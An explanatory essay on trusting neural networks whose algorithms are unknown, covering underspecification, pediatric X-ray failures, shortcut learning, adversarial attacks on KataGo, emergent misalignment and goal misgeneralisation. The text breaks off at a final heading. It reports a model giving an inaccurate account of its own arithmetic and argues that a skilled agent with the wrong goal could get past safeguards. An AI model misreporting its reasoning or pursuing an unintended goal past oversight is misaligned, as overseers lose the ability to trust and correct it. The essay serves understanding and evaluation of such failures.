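# Whether AI systems can be trusted when their internal algorithms are not understood

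## What does it mean to trust a system whose algorithm is unknown?

Neural networks are computer programs that engineers train instead of writing by hand. An automatic procedure runs the program on many examples of a task and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers are close to the right ones. Engineers built most current AI systems this way, from chatbots to software that reads X-rays. They can check a network's answers, but they usually cannot say what procedure it uses to reach them. That makes it hard to know when to rely on the network, especially in situations the examples did not include.

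Medical imaging provides an example. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, using images that came mostly from adults. Among healthy adults, false alarms showed no consistent link with age. Among healthy children under eleven, they were more frequent the younger the child (a correlation of −0.93), whichever data set the network was trained on. A child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so a healthy infant's heart can look enlarged by adult standards. Doctors allow for this with a higher limit for children. The networks had almost nothing in their training data from which to learn this adjustment. Children made up only 4,558 of the 489,743 patients in the public imaging collections that recorded ages well enough to count. There are also few alternatives. *FDA-Regulated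 AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, a study of the US market, reports that only 4.4% of AI devices are specifically labelled for patients under 18.

The networks may have learned to compare the width of the heart with the width of the chest and apply a fixed limit. The false alarms fit that rule, but they would also fit one based on the total amount of pale shadow in the middle of the picture, or several rules mixed together. Erdman and colleagues ruled out one other explanation, that children's images merely differ in contrast, because correcting the contrast did not fix the problem. They did not examine the networks' internal workings to see which rule was in use.

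### How training produces an algorithm that nobody wrote

Each of these networks contains 89 million adjustable numbers, called weights. An X-ray enters as a grid of brightness values. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through simple fixed formulas. It repeats this layer after layer, then outputs p, an estimated probability that the heart is enlarged.

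At each training step, the procedure takes 32 X-rays, half of enlarged hearts and half of normal ones, and measures how wrong the network's estimates are with a number called the loss. If p is the network's estimated probability that a heart is enlarged, the loss is −log p when the heart is enlarged and −log(1 − p) when it is not. For an enlarged heart, the loss is about 0.1 if the estimate is 0.9 and about 2.3 if the estimate is 0.1. The procedure then uses calculus to find the direction in which a slight change to each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this with another 32 images, for up to fifty passes through the data. No one tells the network what a heart is. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they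 learn."

An outside observer sees only part of a network's function, which is its mapping from inputs to outputs. The algorithm is the procedure that computes each output from its input, and different algorithms can produce the same outputs. For example, two programs can sort exam marks in different ways. One swaps neighbouring marks that are in the wrong order until none remain. The other keeps a tally for each mark from 0 to 100, then uses the tallies to write the marks out in order. Their outputs are identical on ordinary exam results, but if the list includes a bonus mark of 104, the first program sorts it and the second has no tally for it.

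The two programs agreed on every input that anyone had tried, but strictly speaking they never computed the same function. The algorithm therefore matters even to someone who only cares about correct outputs. A hospital could ignore how a network works if it could list the network's answer to every possible image, but even a small grey image, 224 pixels square with 256 shades, can take roughly 10^120,000 forms. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of these images, and the algorithm determines how the network answers the rest.

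Real networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza (2023)* reports on small networks that learned addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some treated the two numbers as angles and added them. Others, similar in structure, found the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle and read the answer from the slice containing that point. A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks (2025)*, argues that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract procedure, so whether two networks "use the same algorithm" depends partly on how detailed the description is. For trust, the description has to be detailed enough to predict what the network will do with the next unfamiliar input.

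A system's explanation of its own algorithm can be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the sum, another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it did this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, probably because it learned to explain addition from text that people wrote but had to learn to do addition some other way.

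### Opacity when every number is on view

The algorithm is unknown even though anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight, rerun the network on the same image, or change any number midway and watch the effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this access to that of a physicist who can see and move every particle at will. They borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who analyzed information-processing machines at three levels: what the machine computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries out that algorithm. For the X-ray networks, researchers know the goal they set and the exact arithmetic, but not the algorithm in between.

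The philosopher Paul Humphreys described a related condition in computer simulations, called epistemic opacity. As Durán and Formanek (2018) set out his definition in *Grounds for trust*, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. They read these elements as the steps of a justification. The computer may produce and discard the steps too fast for the person to access them, or she may have every step in front of her but be unable to check them all in finite time. In the stronger form, essential epistemic opacity, the person's nature makes it impossible to know all the steps. Durán and Formanek take "impossible" to mean out of reach for a human being with limited time and mental powers. The X-ray networks are opaque in this stronger sense, since reading out the weights of just one, at one per second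 without a break, would take nearly three years, and the person would still have to do the arithmetic. Durán and Formanek nevertheless hold that a reliable process can justify belief in its results.

Opacity in this sense depends on what the person already knows. Someone who understands a half-adder, the small circuit that adds two binary digits, can take its result as a single justified step without tracing its insides every time, and so can follow a short program all the way down to the chip. A trained network is harder to understand than a simulation. A programmer who writes a weather simulation cannot check its trillions of steps but can state the equations they carry out. Someone who checked every multiplication in a trained network might still be unable to say what procedure they add up to. The opacity at issue with neural networks is this inability to state the algorithm even when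 people can read all the weights.

Interpretability, the study of what a network represents and computes internally, is in effect a search for the missing half-adders. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability (2025)* distinguishes researchers who take a network apart and ask what each piece does from researchers who start with a concept and look for the pieces that match it. Both use a small stock of ideas and tools:

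- A feature is a pattern of internal activity that stands for something, such as a topic or a grammatical role.
- A circuit, or mechanism, is a set of internal parts that together carry out an identifiable step of the computation.
- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the internal activity. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models (2026)*, a probe could detect a collapsed lung from the internals of models whose written reports denied it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, which is weaker than showing that the model uses it.
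- Ablation means disabling a part to see what changes. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the "rabbit" feature from a model that was about to end a rhyming line with that word, the line ended in "habit" instead.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks internal activity into a large number of features, few of them active at once. Researchers turned to it because a single unit of a network often responds to several unrelated things.

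These tools give a partial view of a model. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts, and a person needed hours to analyse how the model processed a few dozen words.

### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

The training distribution is the range of situations the training data came from and how often each occurs. In public chest X-ray data, for example, children are rare. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* puts the share of children's images below 1% in two of the main public collections, below 2% in another and at about 3% in a fourth. An input is out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, if it is absent from the training distribution or extremely rare in it. The boundary is not sharp, since a network may have been trained on images of a few hundred teenagers and almost no infants.

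Novelty also comes in different kinds. One is a new input of a known kind, such as an infant's chest X-ray, where the mix of patients has shifted but the correct reading of each image has not. Another is a new combination of familiar elements, such as a pacemaker and a collapsed lung in the same patient, when the data set has plenty of each but never both together. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow more than a million combinations, so every data set leaves most of them out. The world can also change so that the right answer to the same input is different. Once a new virus spreads, a lung shadow that used to suggest one disease may suggest another, and a network trained the year before cannot reflect this.

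Some inputs do not belong to any category the network has learned. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report (2026)* describes a radiology model that was given one artificial X-ray containing an apple-shaped object and confidently labelled the object a prosthesis, the nearest concept it had learned. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial tool on children, although it had been trained on 262,445 adult X-rays. It made a similar error with a four-year-old who had malformed vessels in the chest wall, marking the right area but labelling it as fluid around the lung and consolidation (filled air spaces), two of the ten findings it could report.

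An AI tool can still work well on patients unlike those it was trained on. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed twenty studies of adult tools on children and found worse performance in all but two, with the largest drops at age two and under. Yet the tool that Agarwal and colleagues tried did well overall. Given one child with a relevant finding and one without, it would score the affected child higher about 94% of the time (91% for ages two to six, 96% for the older children). A doctor who knows that a patient is out-of-distribution therefore knows not to rely on the adult results, but can't tell from that alone how well the tool will do.

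### Reliance, trust and contracts

Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will perform, whatever one thinks of its motives, as when people rely on a stool to hold their weight. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished it from trust, which can be betrayed. Researchers disagree about which word suits AI. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, prefer "trust" because people do attribute intentions to these systems. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, objects that a network is a tool, a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, and that treating it as a person misleads the public. This disagreement matters less than one might expect, because Shen adopts the central idea of Jacovi and colleagues, that trust in an AI system is always trust in a contract, meaning trust that the system will do a stated thing under stated conditions. Trust in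 this sense is reliance with something at stake, and it requires no view about motives.

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, whereas trustworthiness is the system's ability to keep a particular contract. Either can exist without the other. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and they propose testing this by secretly making the model worse and checking whether the user's trust falls. A doctor who trusts a tool because of its polished screen layout will keep trusting the worse version, so by this standard the doctor's trust was unwarranted even while the tool worked well.

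Shen gives the contract a mathematical form, C = (P, T, S), where P is the distribution of inputs the contract covers, T is the set of tasks, and S is a criterion that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. How far someone should trust the system is then the conditional probability P(S = 1 | B), the chance of success given all the available evidence B about its behaviour. The commercial X-ray tool has European clearance for patients aged 14 and over, which fixes part of such a contract and excludes a five-year-old. Agarwal and colleagues in effect tested a new contract for ages two to fourteen, and 958 X-rays from children in that range let them estimate success directly. They left out children under two, whose anatomy and illnesses often differ substantially from those of older children. A hospital with only this study to go on would have to infer the tool's performance on newborns from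 its record on other patients, which is much harder when the algorithm is unknown.

S accounts for the stakes. The tool scores each finding from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm above a cut-off. At the maker's cut-off of 15, it missed 25 of the 200 children with a relevant finding and raised false alarms for 134 of the 758 without one. At 44.5, which Agarwal and colleagues calculated as the best cut-off for these children, false alarms fell to about 58 and misses rose to 40. The results at 44.5 probably overstate the tool's performance, because the researchers chose and tested that cut-off on the same children. Which cut-off is better depends on how much harm a missed illness does compared with a needless scan, and on whether a radiologist will look at the image anyway. Asking whether AI can be trusted leaves out these details. The full question is what evidence justifies relying on a particular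 system for a particular task, over a given range of situations and at given stakes.

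## What does success in familiar situations show about unfamiliar ones?

The usual evidence about a trained network is its score on a held-out test: examples that developers take at random from the same collection as the training data and keep out of training. A high score shows that the network did more than memorise. It settles much less about unfamiliar situations, and the argument for this has three premises:

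1. Many different rules fit the training data equally well.
2. These rules give different answers on some unfamiliar inputs.
3. A score on familiar inputs does not reveal which of the rules the network has learned.

If all three hold, the score does not show how the network will behave on those unfamiliar inputs. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence fits several theories and does not show which is correct.

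### Many rules fit the same data

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied networks that took seven yes-or-no facts as input and gave a yes-or-no answer, so there were only 128 possible inputs. They trained the networks on 64 of them. A rule that gets those 64 right can answer the other 64 in any combination, so 2^64 rules (about 18 billion billion) fit the training data perfectly, but only one of them gives the right answer for all 128 inputs.

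Nearly all of these rules are a jumble that nobody would take seriously, but sensible rules can tie as well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example from epidemic forecasting that needs no neural network. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. If S of the N people in a population can still catch the disease, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

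dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D.

Early in an epidemic almost everyone can catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and the rate is close to (β − 1/D)I. Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. Infections initially grow by 0.2 per day for each current infection both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But 30% of the population is ill at once at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with less than 5% at the peak of the second.

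Like the two programs for sorting exam marks, these two forecasts agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones, which is the second premise. But the difference may not matter. Two image classifiers, for example, might disagree only about pictures of pure static, which no user will ever submit. Only experiments can settle how often such rules disagree on inputs that people care about.

### What a perfect test record proves

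The third premise needs some care because a held-out test does eliminate rules. A typical rule among the 2^64 gets half of the remaining inputs wrong, so a short test would expose it. The surviving rules agree over most of the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues describe the test as providing a contract about average performance on future data from that distribution.

The strength of this contract is easy to work out. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

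p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no failures in 10,000 tests, the bound on the failure rate is about 0.03%. This is strong evidence, and obtaining it doesn't require knowing the system's algorithm. But it applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests.

Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 tests were of an unfamiliar kind, such as infants in a collection of adult X-rays. For infants, n is 10 and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A system that failed on 26% of infants and on no adults would still have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect record. As long as infants make up 0.1% of patients, this system fails about 2.6 times in 10,000 cases, which is within the overall bound. If a children's ward starts using the same system and infants rise to 5% of patients, it fails about 130 times in 10,000, more than forty times the overall bound from the 10,000 flawless tests.

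If a system has never been tested on some kind of case, its record is compatible with any failure rate from 0 to 100% on that kind. Such gaps are normal, since a kind that makes up one case in 100,000 will be missing from about nine in ten test sets of 10,000 cases. To get the 0.03% bound on the failure rate for infants, a hospital would need 10,000 tests on infants.

A system with a perfect record on adults may well do better than this on infants. But to be sure that it will, we have to assume that the network learned a rule that carries over from adults to infants. The calculation does not include that assumption, and the test record does not establish it.

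### Networks that score alike and generalise differently

Two older studies measured how much such rules can differ in practice. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, a hundred times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies began with the same BERT weights and learned from the same data. They differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer. On new examples of the familiar kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

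The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose a shortcut, a cue that gives right answers in the training data but is not what the task is about. In this training data, a sentence made entirely of words from another sentence usually follows from it. The shortcut fails when the subject and object trade places, since "the nurse thanked the judge" does not imply "the judge thanked the nurse". The copies' accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

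The copies averaged 19% on these swaps, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so most relied on the shortcut, and the seed affected how heavily. On one type of passive sentence, all hundred copies scored between 0% and 4%, so they were consistent but almost always wrong. A developer who retrained the model a few times and saw the copies agree could not have inferred from that agreement whether they were right.

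*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reviews later work on the hundred copies. The copies that handled the misleading sentences relatively well used syntax, while the others used something close to an unordered list of words. The two groups also sit in separate basins, which are regions of low loss in the space of possible weights. Training could end in either basin, and copies in both scored about the same on familiar examples.

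D'Amour and colleagues gave the problem its current name in machine learning, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

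The same team tested ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the copies had almost equally good calibration (how closely a model's stated probabilities match the true rates) on the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type that wasn't in the training data.

In an underspecified task, a good rule scores as well as the bad ones on familiar cases, and accidents of training determine which one the model learns. This differs from a conflict between the training data and the real task. If doctors have drawn ink around the suspicious moles in the training photographs, for example, the highest-scoring rule has to use the ink. When the task is only underspecified, correcting the model may not lower its score on familiar cases. D'Amour and colleagues had a model that predicted kidney injury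 from hospital records and relied partly on the time of day. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a version without the time information, and it did just as well on the familiar test.

### Evidence from newer and larger models

BERT and ResNet-50 are small by current standards, but *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports the same pattern in a speech recogniser built on a language model with two billion weights. The researchers trained six initially identical copies on 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings. On new recordings from the same source, the copies' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection of speech, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy with the lowest error rate on the familiar source had the highest. Among three copies of a version with eight billion weights, the difference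 was 0.06 points on the familiar source and 2.66 points on the other collection.

The seed also affected how evenly the copies performed across different groups of speakers. For the group with the most errors, the six copies' results spanned 4.68 points, while the usual error bar for a single copy spanned 1.76. That error bar accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for the chance that another training run would produce a different rule. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the unevenness caused by the seed but did not remove it. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech had made the copies less alike, so the amount of data alone does not explain the improvement.

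Nobody retrains the largest language models dozens of times to compare the copies, so the evidence about them is less direct. Some of it suggests that larger models differ less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of models trained with different seeds. The larger models' predictions became more similar again late in training, while the smaller models' never did. Agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones, so it may also be less reliable for unfamiliar inputs, which are rare by definition.

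As with the networks that learned clock addition, models that behave similarly can work differently inside. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared copies of a very small language model as they learned to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. The copies improved similarly, but the attention heads (parts that pass information between words) that mattered most were in different layers from one copy to another.

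Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller data set. In "emergent misalignment", fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on a much wider range of prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, and the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to see whether a model could fit the narrow data equally well and behave better elsewhere. They found no strong example, but they could predict a fine-tuned model's alignment scores on particular questions from its internal activity before fine-tuning. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour depends at least partly on what the model had already learned.

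As with the passive sentences, consistent behavior can still be wrong. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers gave coding models vague task descriptions and asked for several programs per task. When the models made ten attempts at each task in one standard collection, all ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the vague tasks, depending on the set-up. Yet the models often missed the intended meaning. Although the ambiguity here was in the request and not in the training data, a tester who took agreement as a sign of safety would make the same mistake.

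### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that this difficulty affects generalizing from observations of any kind, not just neural networks. Call an object "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But under the first rule an emerald first dug up in 2051 will be green, and under the second it will be blue. Examining more emeralds before 2050 can't show which rule is right, because every green emerald examined by then fits both.

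Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as contrived just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date in their definitions depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2050, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and bleen otherwise". Goodman's solution was that people are right to use words with a long record of successful predictions to generalize to new cases, a property he called entrenchment.

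A network has no such history with human words. Which rules are natural for it depends on its architecture, training method and data, and these may not be the rules people find natural. The riddle also affects researchers who study a network's internals. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. An internal unit that responds to every doctor might stand for "doctor" or for "male". The training data can't show which, so researchers would have to test the unit on a female doctor or a man who is not a doctor.

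### How far inductive bias narrows the range

The argument shows that a system's scores in familiar situations cannot alone establish how it will behave in unfamiliar ones. Some behaviours are still more likely than others, because an architecture and training method tend to produce certain rules among those that fit the training data. This tendency is called inductive bias.

Every learning method has to favor some possible rules over others. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with the "no free lunch" theorem. If any rule could have produced the data, no learning method does better than another on average. A method can only do well on some of the possible rules, and it works in practice when the world's rules are among them.

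Mingard and colleagues measured this bias and then changed it. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded the rule each setting produced. The probability of a rule fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the rule's complexity, measured by how far a list of its answers can be compressed. The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects nearly cancel, and simple rules keep a substantial share of the total probability that would otherwise go almost entirely to complicated rules.

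The researchers then weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The altered networks still fitted all 64 training inputs, but they did much worse on the other 64 when the correct rule was simple. A learner with no bias did no better than chance. All of these learners did badly when the correct rule was very complicated.

This explains much of why networks succeed on new inputs of a familiar kind, but it helps less with unfamiliar kinds. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a bias towards simplicity improves generalisation only if the truth is simple in a similar sense. With chest X-rays, "apply one limit to every heart" is a simpler rule than "apply a higher limit to young children". Data from adults fit both rules, but the simpler one is wrong for infants.

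There is also practical evidence that models with higher scores in familiar situations do better in unfamiliar ones. D'Amour and colleagues cite research in which image models with more weights and more training data did better on both ordinary and distorted pictures. Their own larger model, Big Transfer, scored 86.2% on ordinary photographs and 55.5% on pixelated ones, compared with ResNet-50's 19.7% on the pixelated ones. A higher score on familiar images is therefore some reason to expect a different, larger model to do better on unfamiliar ones, but it is a much weaker guide to which copy of the same model to trust. Even with Big Transfer, the standard deviation between copies was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones.

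Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it to give the gravitational force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned something like Newton's law, but its answers were poor. When they searched for a formula that fit those answers, they got a different, meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems.

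Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the design was at fault. They simplified the task, gave the network exact coordinates and added noise during training, and they varied how many past positions the network received. When it received only the last two, a probe could read the gravitational force from its internals almost perfectly, as one would expect if the network used Newton's method. When it received a hundred, the probe could instead read the shape of the ellipse, which fits Kepler's method of drawing a curve through past positions and continuing it.

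The second network made more accurate long-range predictions, so a developer who chose by performance in familiar situations would have picked it. But if a collision knocked the planet into a new orbit, a Newton-like rule that uses the last two positions would be correct again as soon as both came after the collision. A curve drawn through a hundred positions would stay wrong for much longer, because most of them would come from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the Newton-like rule is the one that would work far outside the training data.

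They knew the right law before they began, so they knew that two positions were enough and which quantities to probe for. Radiologists and chatbot developers have no such law. Knowledge of inductive bias can help rule out the jumbled rules that make up most of the 2^64, but it rarely helps in choosing between two fairly simple rules that both fit, such as comparing words and following syntax. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit for large models in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. Before training a model, developers can forecast its training loss reasonably well from its size and computing budget, but they cannot yet forecast its robustness or safety-relevant behaviour as well.

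## How have trained systems failed in situations their training lacked?

Developers can rarely predict which rule a network will learn, so much of what they know about how networks behave in unfamiliar situations comes from investigating failures afterwards. In some of these failures, the system lost the skill it had shown on familiar inputs, and in others it kept that skill but pursued the wrong aim.

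### Medical models that learned a misleading cue

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). A neural network was the most accurate. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple statistical formula.

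Another model, trained on the same data, consisted of if-then rules that people could read. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was correct for the patients in the data, and doctors could explain why. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept asthmatics alive, and the training data contained no asthmatics who went without that care.

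The researchers could not read the neural network to check whether it had learned the same rule, so they judged it too risky to use on patients and chose the less accurate formula. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on data from about 14,000 pneumonia patients. It was roughly as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried, and it again showed the asthma pattern, along with a similar one for chronic lung disease. A readable model can reveal a misleading pattern in the data, but it can't prove that a particular network learned it.

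Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on chest X-rays from some hospital systems and tested them on others. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on the outside hospitals. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital in the training data showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another, and a network could identify which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone would have put a pneumonia case above one without pneumonia about 86% of the time, but that shortcut doesn't help at a third hospital.

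During the pandemic, developers often took their X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and their other X-rays from a different one. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on data assembled this way. The networks were almost perfect on new images from the same collections but much worse on images from other hospitals. To find out why, the researchers mapped which pixels most affected the networks' scores and trained a second network to alter images so that they looked positive or negative. Both methods suggested that the networks relied on text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders, as well as on the lungs. This evidence about the cause is more direct than what Caruana's team had, because it came from the networks that failed.

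Such problems persist, as the 2025 work on healthy infants' hearts shows, although that failure came from a lack of infants in the training data rather than a misleading marker.

### Go programs that lose to a weak player

KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go mostly by playing against itself, is much stronger than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program took less than 14% as much computing power to train as KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games.

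The attacking program plays Go so badly that human amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by setting up an unusual position. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a ring, and then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo continues to rate the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until the ring can't be saved. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo-based program. The attacker still won most of its games when KataGo was given enough time to examine ten million possible continuations before each move.

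Self-play probably produced few such rings, since neither side had learned to aim for one. That explains why the situation was unfamiliar, but not which step of KataGo's algorithm goes wrong in it. One suspected cause was KataGo's convolutional architecture, which passes information between neighbouring points on the board and might go wrong when a group of stones loops back on itself.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this idea and two other defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. KataGo's developers had already added ring positions to its training. The researchers repeatedly trained a new attacker and then retrained KataGo against it. They also built a Go program on a transformer, an architecture that can relate distant points directly. Some of these defences stopped the original attack. But a new attacker trained against each defence won roughly four-fifths to nine-tenths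 of its games, usually with another version of the encircling strategy. The transformer's failure suggests that the convolutional architecture was not the whole cause. The retraining results suggest that the defended programs had learned to recognise particular rings, but not a general way to judge whether a ring is safe.

The encircling games show that KataGo plays badly in a small part of Go. Its ability to beat professionals did not reveal this weakness.

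### Skill that serves the wrong goal

An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions, such as a program that plays a video game. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the training procedure adjusts the network to favor actions that led to a numerical reward. The agent can still learn to pursue a goal other than the one the reward was meant to encourage. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

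In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. Software generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

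The rules "get the coin" and "move right" earned the same reward in every training level, so this is another case of several rules fitting the same data. The researchers had correctly rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, but it still learned a different goal.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and they define it in a way that excludes mere blundering. Let τ be a record of the situations an agent met and the actions it took. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that record if some goal guides the behaviour, averaged over the possible goals. Let p_dev(τ) be its probability if the behaviour comes from a mechanical policy that pursues no goal, averaged over the possible policies. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new situation and, on average,

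p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

In other words, the agent's behaviour is better explained by a goal than by no goal, but that goal is not the intended one. An agent that runs into walls at random would earn little reward and fail the second condition. This definition concerns behaviour and does not require the network to store a statement of its goal. The part of the CoinRun agent that chose actions learned to move right, while the part that estimated future reward also relied on a particular location.

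The researchers found similar results in other games:

- In a maze where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training did not settle whether colour or shape mattered, so its inductive bias decided.
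- In a game that rewarded only the opening of chests, each chest used up a key, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests. It had come to treat a means as an end.

More varied training can prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and the agent became much better at going to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that when the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere. The maze was harder to fix because the agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. In each case the researchers knew which two goals to separate, but a developer who has not thought of "move right" as a possible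 goal has no reason to move the coin.

Another approach lets the agent practise in the new situation. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that continued learning on levels where the coin had been moved. It received no information about reward on those levels but still learned to go for the coin. An ordinary agent trained on 100,000 levels ran past the coin.

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a loss of competence, because an incompetent system causes accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. A CoinRun agent that loses its skill falls into the lava and the game ends, but one that keeps its skill gets past every obstacle on the way to the wrong place. Outside a game, those obstacles may include safeguards. Greater ability tends to reduce accidents, but it makes an agent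 with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it. Tests of skill also don't reveal the problem, because the agent is still skilled.

The argument is about how harm grows with ability, but a loss of competence can also do serious harm. A missed collapsed lung can kill a patient. The distinction between ability and goal is also hard to apply to systems that only classify. One could describe the COVID-19 networks as failing to recognise the disease or as competently recognising the hospital. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and work with reinforcement learning partly because it allows them to draw the distinction formally.

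### Language models on real websites

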